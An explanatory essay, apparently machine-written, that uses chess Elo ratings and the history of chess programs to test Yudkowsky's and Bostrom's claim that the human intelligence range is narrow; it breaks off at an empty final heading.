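# Does the wide span of human chess ratings count against the claim that the human range of intelligence is narrow?

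## The narrow-range claim and what a chess rating measures

The narrow-range claim is that all humans, from the least able to the most gifted, sit close together on any absolute scale of intelligence. On this view, the differences look large only because people compare themselves with other people. If the claim is right, a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range should pass the top soon afterwards. The claim's best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a much wider readership.

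Chess is an awkward case for the claim. Competitive players have ratings computed from their results, and human ratings range from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the peak that the Norwegian champion Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Computer programs took four to five decades to cross that range, which is too long to count as "soon afterwards". Whether this counts against the claim depends on what "narrow" means and what a rating measures.

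### Yudkowsky's argument and Bostrom's version

*My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contrasts two drawings of intelligence as a line. The first puts the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, which is how intelligence looks in daily life, where people deal only with humans. The second puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end, and the line continues to the right. Yudkowsky defends the second drawing by arguing that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ only by minor genetic differences, which he calls "engine tweaks". He argues that the village idiot and a chimpanzee differ in the design of their brains, and he takes this gap to be vastly larger.

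Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, saw the second drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky's answer is mostly about other minds that could exist, such as the planet-sized minds of science fiction. He admits that fiction is no evidence, but he also argues that evolution shaped human brains for hunting and for disputes over food, and that people with trillions of synapses still need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. These are reasons to think the ceiling is high, but they don't show how far apart people are, except in the sense that any distance looks small on a long enough scale.

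The essay contains no forecast of how fast a machine would cover the human stretch. For that step one has to go to Yudkowsky's chapter in the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, also from 2008. There he imagines an "AI arrow" that creeps past the mouse and the chimpanzee, looking merely dumb to human observers the whole way, and then goes from below the dullest human to beyond Einstein in about a month. Put together, the argument runs like this:

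1. All human brains share one design.
2. The design distance between the least and the most able human is therefore tiny beside the distance between a chimpanzee and a human.
3. The work of building a machine mind grows roughly with the design distance that the builders have to cover.
4. So a machine that has taken decades to reach the bottom of the human range will need little more work, and little more time, to pass the top.

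Yudkowsky does not spell out the third step, though his conclusion needs it. The second step is also less secure than it looks. Mice have a hippocampus and a cerebellum too, so a list of shared parts cannot by itself show that people are close together. The argument depends on the claim that the remaining differences are only tweaks, and tweaks can matter a great deal. Bostrom (2014) writes on the first page of *Superintelligence* that "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" produced the great leap in ability from the apes' common ancestor to humans. If small changes did that, a small difference in design between two people is weak evidence that they will perform alike.

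Bostrom nonetheless reproduces Yudkowsky's line, which runs from the mouse through the chimp and the village idiot to Einstein, and quotes the passage about the arrow. He also compares AI progress to a train. Superhuman intelligence is the next stop, a short distance after human-level machine intelligence, and the train is likely to "swoosh right by" Humanville Station. He repeated the image in a TED talk, which Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, quotes at length. In the talk, Bostrom describes AI researchers working hard for many years to reach the mouse, many more to reach the chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot, then finding themselves past the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

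Bostrom's reasons in the book differ from Yudkowsky's and mostly don't depend on human brains being alike. He distinguishes the difficulty of reaching roughly human ability from the difficulty of going well beyond it, and argues that people too readily assume the second is greater. Programmers might lack one key insight for years, then find it and produce a system that jumps from below the human range to above it. A system that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed could work through the Library of Congress in weeks. Its owners could also buy more hardware. All of this could be true even if people differed enormously in intelligence.

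His confidence also varies. In the caption to the drawing, he writes that building a machine as smart as the village idiot will "almost certainly" be harder and take longer than improving it until it outdoes every human. In the main text beside it, he concludes only that the difficulty of improving the algorithms of the first human-level AI is hard to predict and could be low in some circumstances, which is all his arguments support.

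### Three things "narrow" can mean

People who argue over the drawing often have different claims in mind, and a chess rating bears on each of them differently.

The simplest version of the narrow-range claim, *narrow results*, is that the worst and best humans perform almost alike on a given task, compared with the whole range of possible performance.

Yudkowsky's arrow and Bostrom's train concern a different claim, that once engineers have a machine that performs like a weak human, they need little further effort or time to build one that beats the strongest. This is a *narrow building gap*, and it can exist even where human performance varies widely. For example, people differ a great deal in how fast they multiply, yet the first electronic computers that could multiply were already far faster than any person.

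The narrow-range claim can also be about what people can learn. *Skill* is how well someone performs a task now, however they acquired the ability. *Learning capacity* is how much skill someone gains from a given amount of practice and instruction. Most adults could not read a thousand years ago, but in most countries they now can. Schooling caused this large change in skill; nobody supposes that brains improved. So the members of a population may differ greatly in skill but little in learning capacity, because some had lessons and others did not. *Narrow learning capacity* is the claim that people differ little in learning capacity.

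The anatomical part of Yudkowsky's argument most directly supports the claim that people differ little in their capacity to learn. A shared brain design is a reason to expect people to learn in similar ways and at broadly similar rates, but it is a much weaker reason to expect someone who has never studied chess to play as well as someone who has studied it for twenty years.

### The Elo rating

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the system that most chess organisations now use. An Elo rating is a number whose only job is to forecast results. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The *expected score* is the average result that the formula gives for a player, and it depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

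E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

Two players with the same rating each have an expected score of 0.5. When the ratings differ, the model's odds are the stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's. These odds equal 10^(gap/400), where the gap is the difference in ratings, so every 400 points multiplies them by ten.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score | Model odds |
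|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.24 | about 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 10 to 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 100,000 to 1 |

After each game the organisers change the player's rating by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant, often 20. Suppose a player rated 1500 beats one rated 1700. The winner's expected score was 0.24, so the winner gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points. If the same player had lost, they would have lost only about 5 points, because a loss was the more likely result. Over many games, each player's rating settles near the level at which expected and actual scores match.

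Nobody has tested the last row of the table by experiment. At odds of 100,000 to 1, the weaker player should score about one point, a single win or two draws, in 100,001 games, which would take 34 years at eight games a day. The figure is calculated from smaller rating gaps. Players rated 800 do poorly against players rated 1200, who do poorly against players rated 1600, and so on up, and the model multiplies the odds at each step. This works only if strength behaves like a single quantity across the whole range and players at each step actually meet. Ratings are therefore comparable only within a *rating pool*, a set of players who play one another. An 800 on a website and an 800 from a national federation may not mean the same strength, and FIDE, the international federation, no longer publishes ratings below 1400.

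With that warning, the numbers correspond roughly to familiar levels of skill. A player around 800 knows the rules, has played for some weeks or months, and regularly leaves pieces where the opponent can take them for nothing. An ordinary club player is rated around 1500, seldom gives a piece away like that, and can spot a combination two or three moves deep. A player at 2200 is a master, normally after years of serious study, and the United States federation gives its national master title at that level. FIDE's grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500 at some point in a career. Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest rating any human has reached on FIDE's list.

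These landmarks are almost evenly spaced. The club player (1500) is 700 points above the beginner (800), which under the model means odds of about 56 to 1. The ordinary master (2200) is another 700 points above the club player, and Carlsen at his best (2882) was 682 points above the master, or odds of about 51 to 1. The whole span is 2,082 points, or odds of roughly 160,000 to 1.

Only differences between chess ratings carry information, so Carlsen's rating of 2882 does not mean he was 3.6 times as good as a beginner rated 800. If FIDE added 1,000 points to everybody's rating tomorrow, every forecast would stay the same, but the ratio would fall to about 2.2. The factor of 160,000 is correct as the odds under the rating model, but it is not a ratio of mental power.

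In a made-up game, two people play for single points, and the better one wins each point 55% of the time. If a game is a single point, the Elo gap between them is about 35. If a game is 1,001 points and goes to whoever wins more of them, the better player wins about 99.9% of games, and the gap is about 1,250. Each player's skill is the same in both versions, but the longer game gives a small, steady advantage more chances to affect the result. Chess is not a string of independent points, but it does consist of dozens of decisions in a row, and a player who decides slightly better each time will win much more often. So ratings alone can't show whether a large gap comes from a small or a large difference in the quality of each decision.

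Chess ratings also don't measure how much practice a player needed to reach them. If one player reaches 1500 after 300 hours and another after 5,000, they have the same skill, but the difference in hours suggests very different capacities for learning chess.

### What chess would have to show

Evidence against *narrow results* would have to show that humans fill a large part of the distance between the worst and best possible play, with every player measured in the same way. The 2,082-point span doesn't show this by itself, because a rating point is specific to the game and the scale has no natural length. Random moves are a reasonable floor, and perfect play would be the ceiling if anyone could estimate its rating. If humans fill only a sliver of that distance, the claim survives in chess, however impressive the odds look. If they fill half of it, the drawing that puts Einstein right next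 to the village idiot is wrong for this task.

A slow crossing would be evidence against a *narrow building gap*, so the four to five decades that programs took to climb from beginner to champion are directly relevant, in a way that ratings alone could not be. Yudkowsky and Bostrom compare the human range with the road leading up to it, so whether the climb was slow depends on how long it took to build a machine that played like a beginner. The number of years also isn't a direct measure of effort, because programs can improve through new ideas or through faster computers running old ones. A claim that little work remains is in more trouble if the climb took many new ideas than if it mostly waited for hardware. It also matters whether one is timing a whole field, with each generation of engineers building on the last, or a single system that improves during its own training.

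Even a very slow crossing in chess could prove only so much, because a chess program does one thing and both men were writing about machines with general intelligence. Someone who holds the narrow-range claim can grant that chess took decades and still expect a general machine to cross the human range quickly, on the ground that chess programmers were working on a different problem. But anyone who argues this way can no longer cite fast crossings in single games as support.

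*Narrow learning capacity* is the hardest of the claims to test with ratings because it concerns people who have practiced equally, and chess players almost never have. Chess would count against it if people who had put in similar hours, with similar teaching and from a similar age, still ended up many hundreds of points apart. If the span shrank to a few hundred points once the hours were matched, most of the gap between 800 and 2882 would come from accumulated study, and the shared-brain argument would be mostly unaffected.

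Even if equally practised players differed widely in rating, we would still need to find out whether the fast learners in chess are the people with high *general cognitive ability*, meaning whatever intelligence tests have in common, usually reported as IQ. The narrow-range claim is about intelligence, and a talent that helped only with chess would make people unequal at chess without changing Einstein's position on Yudkowsky's line.

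## Chess programs from 1957 to 2006

AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on the pace of AI, has published two estimates of how long chess programs took to cross the human range. The older page, *The range of human intelligence*, gives roughly forty years to get from a rating of 1300 to 2800. The newer one, Katja Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), gives about 49 years from beginner to superhuman level. Combining the two into "2,000 points in forty years" is correct only if the crossing began in 1957, at about 800, and ended in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. Grace ends it in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list. The highest human rating up to then was Kasparov's 2851.

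### The two charts behind the figures

Grace's timeline starts with what is usually described as the first complete chess program, which Alex Bernstein and his colleagues wrote for an IBM mainframe. Its rating of 800 comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec. His *ROBOT* (1998) describes a steady rise from 800 ("infant") in 1956 to over 2700 ("world champion") in 1997. Grace looked for his sources and found none.

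The other chart Grace had, from L. Stephen Coles's *Computer Chess* in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. That can't be right for full games of chess. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, Alan Turing published the first program that could play a full game in 1951, and he had worked it out on paper. Grace thought Moravec was more reliable than Coles. Moravec's later date also shortens the time machines took to cross the human range, so any error in it favours the narrow-range claim.

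The forty-year figure on the older AI Impacts page comes from Coles's chart, part of which is a forecast. AI Impacts dates Coles's article to 2002, but he evidently wrote it in 1993, since he describes Kasparov's break with FIDE that year as a current crisis and IBM's Deep Blue as unfinished. He had observed programs gaining about 40 points a year and human champions gaining about 2, and he calculated that programs would catch up with the champions in 1997, at a rating of about 2820.

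This was an excellent forecast of the date. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½, the first time a reigning champion had lost a match to a computer (Internet Chess Club, 2025). The fit to the early years is much worse. A line with Coles's slope through his crossing point passes 1300 in 1959, before any program had a tournament rating, and 800 in about 1946, before anyone had written a chess program.

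### Ratings that programs earned against people

The record of measured ratings begins with Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT. It drew one game and lost four in the 1966 Massachusetts amateur championship, for a US federation rating of 1243, according to the online history *Computers and Chess*. Most of the later ratings come from *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (Berliner, 1988), which reviews two decades of record ratings. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, led the team behind the machine Hitech at Carnegie Mellon University. The rating for Deep Thought, the direct ancestor of Deep Blue, comes from the Chessprogramming wiki.

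| Program | Builders | Date | US rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Hack VI | Greenblatt, MIT | 1966, first tournament | 1243 |
| Mac Hack VI | Greenblatt, MIT | 1966–67 | about 1440 |
| Chess 4.x, early versions | Slate and Atkin, Northwestern University | 1970s | about 1600 |
| Chess 4.6, on a faster computer | Slate and Atkin | 1970s | about 1900 |
| Belle | Thompson and Condon, Bell Labs | by 1983 | 2203 |
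| Hitech | Berliner's group | October 1985 | 2233 |
| Hitech | Berliner's group | July 1988 | 2405 |
| Deep Thought | Hsu and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon | 1988 | 2551 |

Moravec's chart fits the early part of this record better than Coles's does. A straight line between Moravec's two endpoints gives about 1310 for 1967, which lies between Mac Hack's two figures, while Coles's line gives 1620, at least 180 points too high. Coles's chart fits the 1980s better. Its line gives 2260 for 1983 and 2460 for 1988, close to the real machines' ratings, while Moravec's line is 120 to 270 points below those ratings. Neither chart's errors are large enough to make the programs' crossing of the human range, which took decades, look as if it took a few years.

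The rates of progress follow from the same numbers:

| Stretch | Points | Years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (Moravec's figure, 1957) to Mac Hack at 1440 (1967) | 640 | 10 | 64 |
| Mac Hack to Belle at 2203 (1983) | 763 | 16 | 48 |
| Belle to Hitech at 2405 (1988) | 202 | 5 | 40 |
| Strong master at 2400 (1988) to champion at 2850, ending with Deep Blue (1997) | 450 | 9 | 50 |
| The same 450 points, ending with Rybka (2006) | 450 | 18 | 25 |
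| Whole range, 800 to about 2820 (1957–1997) | 2,020 | 40 | 50 |
| Whole range, 800 to 2902 (1957–2006) | 2,102 | 49 | 43 |

The first row is uncertain because nobody knows where its rating of 800 came from. If the stretch ends with Mac Hack's first rating of 1243 in 1966 instead, the rate falls to 49 points a year. Otherwise the pace is surprisingly even until the last stretch, where the rate depends on when one thinks computers overtook the world champion. Berliner made a similar calculation in 1988. He got 965 points in 22 years, or about 45 a year, and concluded that a computer could be world champion by 1998.

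He also explained why a machine's rating isn't quite like a person's. Hitech gained 126 points between October 1985 and July 1986, and he put much of the rise down to opponents who didn't take it seriously and threw away winning positions. The next 46 points took two years. By then about a third of players were refusing to play computers, as the rules allowed, and about 80% of the rest seemed well prepared. Some had collected every Hitech game they could find. So a program's rating depended partly on how used to it its opponents were.

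Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tried to get around the shortage of games by rating the moves themselves. *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* compares each move in the famous human–computer events with the choices of a strong later engine, Rybka 3, and converts the accuracy into a rating. It rates Chess 4.7 at 2120 in 1978, Belle at 2180 in 1983, Deep Thought at 2780 in 1988 and Deep Blue at 2850 in 1997. The error bars are very wide (plus or minus 490 for Chess 4.7 and 190 for Deep Blue), and Regan admits that the method measures similarity to Rybka 3, which probably overrates computers. He still concludes that the early estimates of computers' ratings were "basically right". This is useful support for the tournament record because his method doesn't use game results.

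### When the programs passed the champion

The 1997 match is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, as Grace also cautions. Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a rating advantage of about 58 points, but if one of its wins had been a loss, Kasparov would have won the match by the same margin. In 1996 an earlier version had scored 2 out of 6 against him, equivalent to a rating deficit of about 120 points. In Chess Tigers' *MvM excerpt*, a grandmaster who later played computers says he is "absolutely convinced" that Kasparov was still much stronger, and blames the result on bad luck and nerves.

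The 2006 date has a different problem, which is that it compares ratings from separate pools. The Swedish Chess Computer Association tests programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. It uses thousands of games, far more than any match, but Regan points out that those games do not connect to the human rating system. The 51-point gap between Rybka's 2902 and Kasparov's 2851 could easily be an accident of how each pool was set up.

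Regan lists the results of matches between programs and leading grandmasters. In 2002 Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title. In 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with Fritz X3D. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. So the best programs were about level with the best humans in 2002 and 2003 and ahead of them by 2005 or 2006. The Swedish list seems to have given roughly the right year, even though the comparison behind it doesn't strictly work.

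On this reading, programs took about 14 years, at some 32 points a year, to gain the last 450 points and equal the human champion, and a few more years to take a clear lead. This was slower than before, but not dramatically so. Going from strong master to champion accounted for a fifth of the total rating gain and took about a third of the time.

The hardware also changes during Grace's crossing, which starts with a mainframe and ends with a program that ran on a desktop computer. The Swedish list rated the kind of machine people had at home. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* notes that the list began in 1984 with the Novag Super Constellation at 1631. Belle was already some 570 points higher. Home machines then gained 1,271 points in 22 years, or about 58 a year, as they caught up with the one-off machines. The crossing should therefore end a little before 2006 if only the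 strongest computer of each period is counted.

The list is better evidence of how steadily programs improved than of when that improvement ended. AI Impacts checked it for sudden leaps between 1984 and 2018 and found none equal to ten years of ordinary progress. The largest, in 2008, was equal to about four years, and part of it came from a switch to faster computers. The ratings cover the upper half of the human range, so they suggest that programs passed through club, master and grandmaster strength without skipping any. These ratings still need some caution, since Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) extracted its early values by hand from a video, though the primary data came from the Swedish association.

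### How much work the years contained

Experts expected programs to cross the human range quickly. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world's best player within ten years. In 1968 John McCarthy, another founder, bet the Scottish champion David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy was rated 2380 and the best program around 1440, so McCarthy expected programs to gain about 94 points a year, twice the pace they achieved. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4½–1½, but he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in 1989.

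Coles asked Simon about the failed prediction in the 1960s. Simon stood by it, saying he had expected more people to work on the problem, so ten years' worth of effort hadn't yet gone into it. His defense has some merit. A handful of small university teams did most of the work between Mac Hack and Deep Thought, and Dr. Dobb's carried a 1993 estimate that Deep Blue's development would cost IBM only about a million dollars. Calendar years alone make chess look like a harder engineering problem than it was.

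Better programming also contributed to progress in these years, alongside faster computers. Berliner (1990) wrote in an online discussion that Hitech had risen from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 with no increase in the speed of its hardware. The gain came from better chess knowledge and better search. Moravec attributes progress over the whole forty years to a handful of good ideas and a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. Hitech's 263-point gain took sustained programming work within the human range, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow building gap.

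### Large compared with what?

The older AI Impacts page concludes from this history that humans don't occupy a narrow band of what machines can do, and that the human range is large relative to the space below it. In chess and other games, machines improved gradually across the human levels for decades, whereas Yudkowsky's drawing suggests a quick crossing. In reply to the shared-brain argument, the page says that runners' bodies also have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as the mediocre.

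Grace warns that without knowing why people differ, "we cannot conclude much at all about the likely pace of progress in AI". Her main reason is that harmful mutations would make people differ whether or not brains are easy to improve. She also allows that general intelligence may behave differently from skill at board games, perhaps because training makes less difference to it, and that AI which improves itself might cross the human range much faster. Her evidence therefore supports a modest claim about how wide the range is, but is only a weak guide to how fast AI will cross it.

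But the claim about width has a problem in chess, because it compares the human range with the space below it, and in chess that space is almost empty. By Grace's own 2020 estimate, programs took about zero years to go from playing at all to playing like a beginner. She adds that her sources aren't very reliable, and *Computer chess*, an encyclopedia text reposted on Lichess, says the early programs played so badly that even a beginner could beat them.

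If the sceptics are right, programs didn't reach beginner level until Mac Hack entered its first tournament in 1966, 15 years after Turing's paper program of 1951. They then took another 31 years to cross the human range if the crossing ended with Deep Blue, or 40 if it ended with Rybka. So even on generous assumptions, programs took at least twice as long to cross the human range as to reach it.

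The 15 years don't correspond to anything on Yudkowsky's line, though they look like clear support for Grace. No mouse or chimpanzee plays chess, so chess has no counterpart to the line's long stretch before humans. Bernstein's team wrote the rules in directly, so their machine didn't have to see, learn a rule or understand what an opponent wants. Any program that follows the rules and looks a move or two ahead is already near the bottom of the human range, and all the remaining work lies above that point. The human range in chess is wide relative to the space below it mostly because that space is so small. Everyone in this dispute agrees that there is a great deal of space below the human range of general intelligence, but they disagree about how much.

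In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex suggests why people might start so near the floor. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a couple of sums a second. A brain that evolved for swinging through trees might play chess in the same roundabout way, with good players able to use more of its real power. Alexander doubts that this is a general explanation, because driving uses exactly the abilities brains evolved for, yet self-driving cars still seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers when he wrote.

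AI Impacts timed other tasks in the same way, and in one of them programs crossed the human range much faster. In Go, programs took at most 19 years from the first one in 1968 to reach beginner level, and more than 30 from there to reach the top in 2017 (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). In draughts, they took about 4 years to reach beginner level and about 38 more to 1994, when the program Chinook took the title after six draws because the champion, Marion Tinsley, had to withdraw with cancer (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020). In sorting photographs into categories, however, they took over 14 years to match an untrained person and only 3 more, from 2012 to 2015, to pass a trained one (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*, 2020). This long approach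 and short crossing is what Bostrom's train would lead one to expect, but the comparison is rough. The untrained level was the median of five people, who got 81% right, and the trained level was the better of two annotators, who had practised on a few hundred images and got 5.1% wrong. Nobody practises labelling photographs for twenty years, as people do to become chess grandmasters. If chess players stopped after a few hundred practice positions, programs would have crossed their range much sooner too.

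### Superhuman and subhuman at once

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's drawing convincing before he read Grace's evidence, and he wanted an explanation that fit both. One of his suggestions is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and their average happens to fall inside the human range for decades, even though they don't really resemble mediocre humans. His example is again the self-driving car, which has faster reflexes than any driver and never gets lost but copes badly with ice or an animal on the road.

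In 1978, Ken Thompson challenged the American grandmaster Walter Browne to win a queen-against-rook ending against a computer that had worked out every position. Players had thought this ending fairly simple because they assumed that the rook must stay near its king, but the computer moved the rook away and kept the game going. According to Regan, Browne failed on his first attempt. On his second, after much study, he captured the rook on the last move the rules allowed. So a machine could already defend one small part of chess better than a grandmaster expected, in the same year that Levy, a player well below grandmaster strength, beat the best program of the day in a match.

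The programs' weaknesses lasted just as long. Berliner wrote in 1988 that players above about 2500 could still out-calculate Hitech and that the very best would keep finding gaps in computers' knowledge. Alexander adds that for years after Deep Blue's win, people could use anti-computer strategies, and that teams of a human and a computer outplayed either alone. Ratings based on whole games don't show these differences. A program and a person both rated 1900 score equally well against the same opponents but may lose for entirely different reasons.

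If programs moved through the human range this way, the slow crossing is weaker evidence about the distance between people than it seems. The time would depend on how long programmers took to fix the worst parts of a machine's play, or to make the best parts good enough to compensate. Neither has much to do with the difference between a club player's brain and Kasparov's. Someone could therefore accept that the crossing took forty-nine years and still hold that the human range is narrow. But "human level" would no longer be a definite point on the line, which is also a problem for the image of a train passing a station.

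Other attempts to place machines on a human scale have met the same difficulty. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* compared programs with people in five areas, including poker and image classification, and found that in some tasks the differences were of kind rather than degree. Its focus shifted from ranking the programs to describing where they were stronger or weaker.

Alexander accepted that machines are uneven, but still found it surprising that "way superhuman" and "way subhuman" abilities should so often average out to something in the human range. If that range were tiny, most averages ought to miss it. A commenter under his post suggested that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both sides have a chance, so the close contests are the ones that get remembered and timed. Nobody stages a match at compiling spreadsheets, which machines would win at once, or at political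 glad-handing, which they would lose.

This is a serious objection to any argument from a list of games, and it may explain why most of the AI Impacts cases show slow crossings. It works less well for chess. Turing and Claude Shannon took up chess around 1950 because it seemed to require thought. No machine could then challenge a serious player, and nobody could have known that programs would spend the next half-century within the range of human ability.

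## From random moves to perfect play: how much of the scale people fill

Programs needed decades to gain the 2,082 points between a beginner at 800 and Carlsen at 2882, but that doesn't tell us whether 2,082 points is a large part of the possible range. To work that out, we need ratings for random play and perfect play, which tournaments don't provide. Engine programmers, a computer scientist and various forum contributors have estimated both. Their figures imply that people fill about 40% to 70% of the scale, though these estimates are much less reliable than ordinary ratings.

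### The bottom: random moves

A random mover is a program that picks blindly among its legal moves. It leaves its queen open to capture and can't reliably finish a won game. In the forum thread *chess elo of random play*, one contributor considers a random mover with two rooks against a lone king, an ending that beginners learn early. Of the rooks' 28 legal moves, one brings checkmate nearer and three give a rook away. By the contributor's rough calculation, the random mover is about 435 times as likely to lose a rook as to give mate.

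A player that moves at random would lose every game against a strong one in any match short enough to play, so testers rate it through a ladder of intermediate players. The programmer Tom Murphy built such a ladder by diluting the engine Stockfish with a set percentage of random moves and adding dozens of odd algorithms. These include Pacifist, which avoids captures, and Generous, which offers its pieces to the opponent. Coulom (2019), in *Elo World, a framework for benchmarking weak chess engines*, recommended Murphy's paper to other engine programmers. On Murphy's ladder, the random player was rated 477.

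The volunteer-run Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which rank engines by playing them against one another, give a lower rating, 210, to a random mover called BrutusRND. Both ratings are probably too high. In the thread *"random mover" chess programs*, Adam Hair notes that BrutusRND drew 64 games, mostly because several opponents couldn't give checkmate even with an overwhelming advantage in pieces. A contributor to *Near-random movers* adds that many very weak engines are weak only because of bugs, and that occasionally a bug doesn't appear for a whole game and the engine beats a much stronger opponent. The rating software can account for such results only by moving the two engines' ratings closer together, which compresses the bottom of the scale.

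Very weak players, rated 400 to 500 on chess websites, know how the pieces move and can spot a capture, and a contributor to the thread on random play expects them to beat a random mover consistently. If a player rated 450 scored 99 points out of 100 against one, the Elo formula would put the random mover about 800 points lower, at roughly −350. Nobody has run this match, but a rating of 477 is harder to believe, since it would make the random mover as good as these players.

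A player who tries to lose can do worse than random. A contributor who tried to lose to BrutusRND guessed that the worst possible play is only about 200 points below BrutusRND's level. Random play is still the more useful floor, because the question is how far people get when they are trying to win.

The lowest human rating is vague too. Regan reports in seminar notes (*CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday*, University at Buffalo, 2025) that many active FIDE players make larger errors than FIDE's minimum rating of 1400 implies. Some people also play worse than the beginner rated 800. If the human range began at 450, it would be 350 points longer, assuming website ratings could be read on the same scale.

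### The top: perfect play

Every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, if neither side errs afterwards. A perfect player never makes a move that worsens this result. Nearly everyone believes that the starting position is a draw, although no computer can prove it. If it is, a perfect player's rating has a limit, because a strong opponent will sometimes draw.

In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, Regan (2012) applied this argument to Vladimir Kramnik, who was rated about 2800. If Kramnik drew one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, his expected score would be 0.01, which corresponds to a gap of about 800 points. The perfect player could therefore be rated no higher than 3600.

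Regan's 2025 notes give a newer version. He calls a player "top-class" if it can expect to score at least 25% against any opponent, including one that knows its habits. He thinks it plausible that the best engines already qualify, given plenty of time and enough variation in their moves that nobody can steer them into a prepared trap. A 25% score corresponds to a rating gap of about 190 points, so if Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player, even a perfect one, can be rated higher than the 3800s. Regan treats 3500 to 4000 as the reasonable range for perfect play.

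His other way of estimating the ceiling uses the moves themselves. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) models how players at each rating choose among the available moves. An engine first puts a value on each reasonable move in a position. The model then estimates how likely a player is to choose each one, with one parameter for how well the player notices small differences in value and another for how reliably the player avoids bad moves. Regan and Haworth found a smooth relation between the model's results and Elo ratings, and little or no rating inflation over the years. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), FIDE now uses Regan's system to look for cheating.

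In the 2012 paper, Regan used the fitted model to calculate how much players at each rating would give away per move in a fixed set of world championship positions. The average was 0.057 of a pawn for a 2700 player and 0.088 for a 2200 player, after an adjustment that makes errors count for less when one side is well ahead. The straight line that best fits the ratings from 2200 to 2700 is:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

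A player who made no errors would have a rating of 3571. This agrees well with the argument from Kramnik's draws, but Regan again measured errors against the choices of Rybka 3, so a player better than that engine would be marked wrong for some of its best moves.

Regan's newer estimates of a perfect rating depend heavily on the data and method. Games from the second half of 2024 gave only 3193, which is below the published ratings of existing engines. Games from January 2025 gave about 3500, but only with a curved fit. When he instead measured how often players chose the engine's top move, the line reached 100% agreement at a rating above 5000. He doesn't believe that figure, because leading engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time, and the line reaches 75% at a rating within the range he considers reasonable. His data came from an engine with a strength of about 3100 to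 3200, and he warns that any estimate above 3100 needs other evidence.

The slowing progress of chess engines is weak evidence that they have little room left to improve. In the ratings at the longest time limit that Computer Chess Index (2026) publishes, Stockfish gained 170 points between November 2018 and July 2021, but only 102 in the four and a half years after that. The gains might also have shrunk because strong engines now draw so often that further improvement barely shows in their results.

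Logic alone allows a far higher ceiling. A player who always narrows the choice to three sensible moves, at least one of them perfect, and then picks at random would play a perfect 40-move game with a probability of at least 1 in 3^40, and would then score at least a draw. That limits the gap between this player and a perfect one to about 7,750 points. Carlsen is surely better than this player, so perfect play can't be rated above about 10,600. Nobody thinks the true figure is anywhere near that, but ruling it out takes evidence from games.

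### The share

For the random mover, −350 can serve as the low estimate and 477 as the high one. For perfect play, the low estimate is 3500, the bottom of Regan's range, and the high one is 5000, the figure he rejects. The table divides the scale into the part below a beginner at 800, the human range from 800 to 2882, and the part above 2882.

| Random mover | Perfect play | Below the beginner | Beginner to champion | Above the champion |
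|---|---|---|---|---|
| 477 | 3500 | 11% | 69% | 20% |
| 477 | 5000 | 7% | 46% | 47% |
| −350 | 3500 | 30% | 54% | 16% |
| −350 | 5000 | 21% | 39% | 40% |

None of these rows looks like Yudkowsky's drawing, where the village idiot and Einstein are almost on top of each other. Even with perfect play at the logical limit of 10,600 and the random mover at −350, people would fill 19% of the scale. The simplest version of the narrow-range claim, *narrow results*, therefore fails for chess.

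If Regan's line relating rating to error held all the way down, a beginner at 800 would give away about 0.18 of a pawn per move and Carlsen at his peak about 0.045, a quarter as much. A random mover constantly gives away pieces, so half a pawn per move is probably an underestimate of its average error. Even at that figure, the line would put it near −4,100, and people would fill about 27% of the distance from there to 3571. This estimate is far outside Regan's data, because he fitted the line only to strong players. Still, the floor can move by thousands of points when the measure changes from game results to the quality of moves.

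### Why the share is shaky

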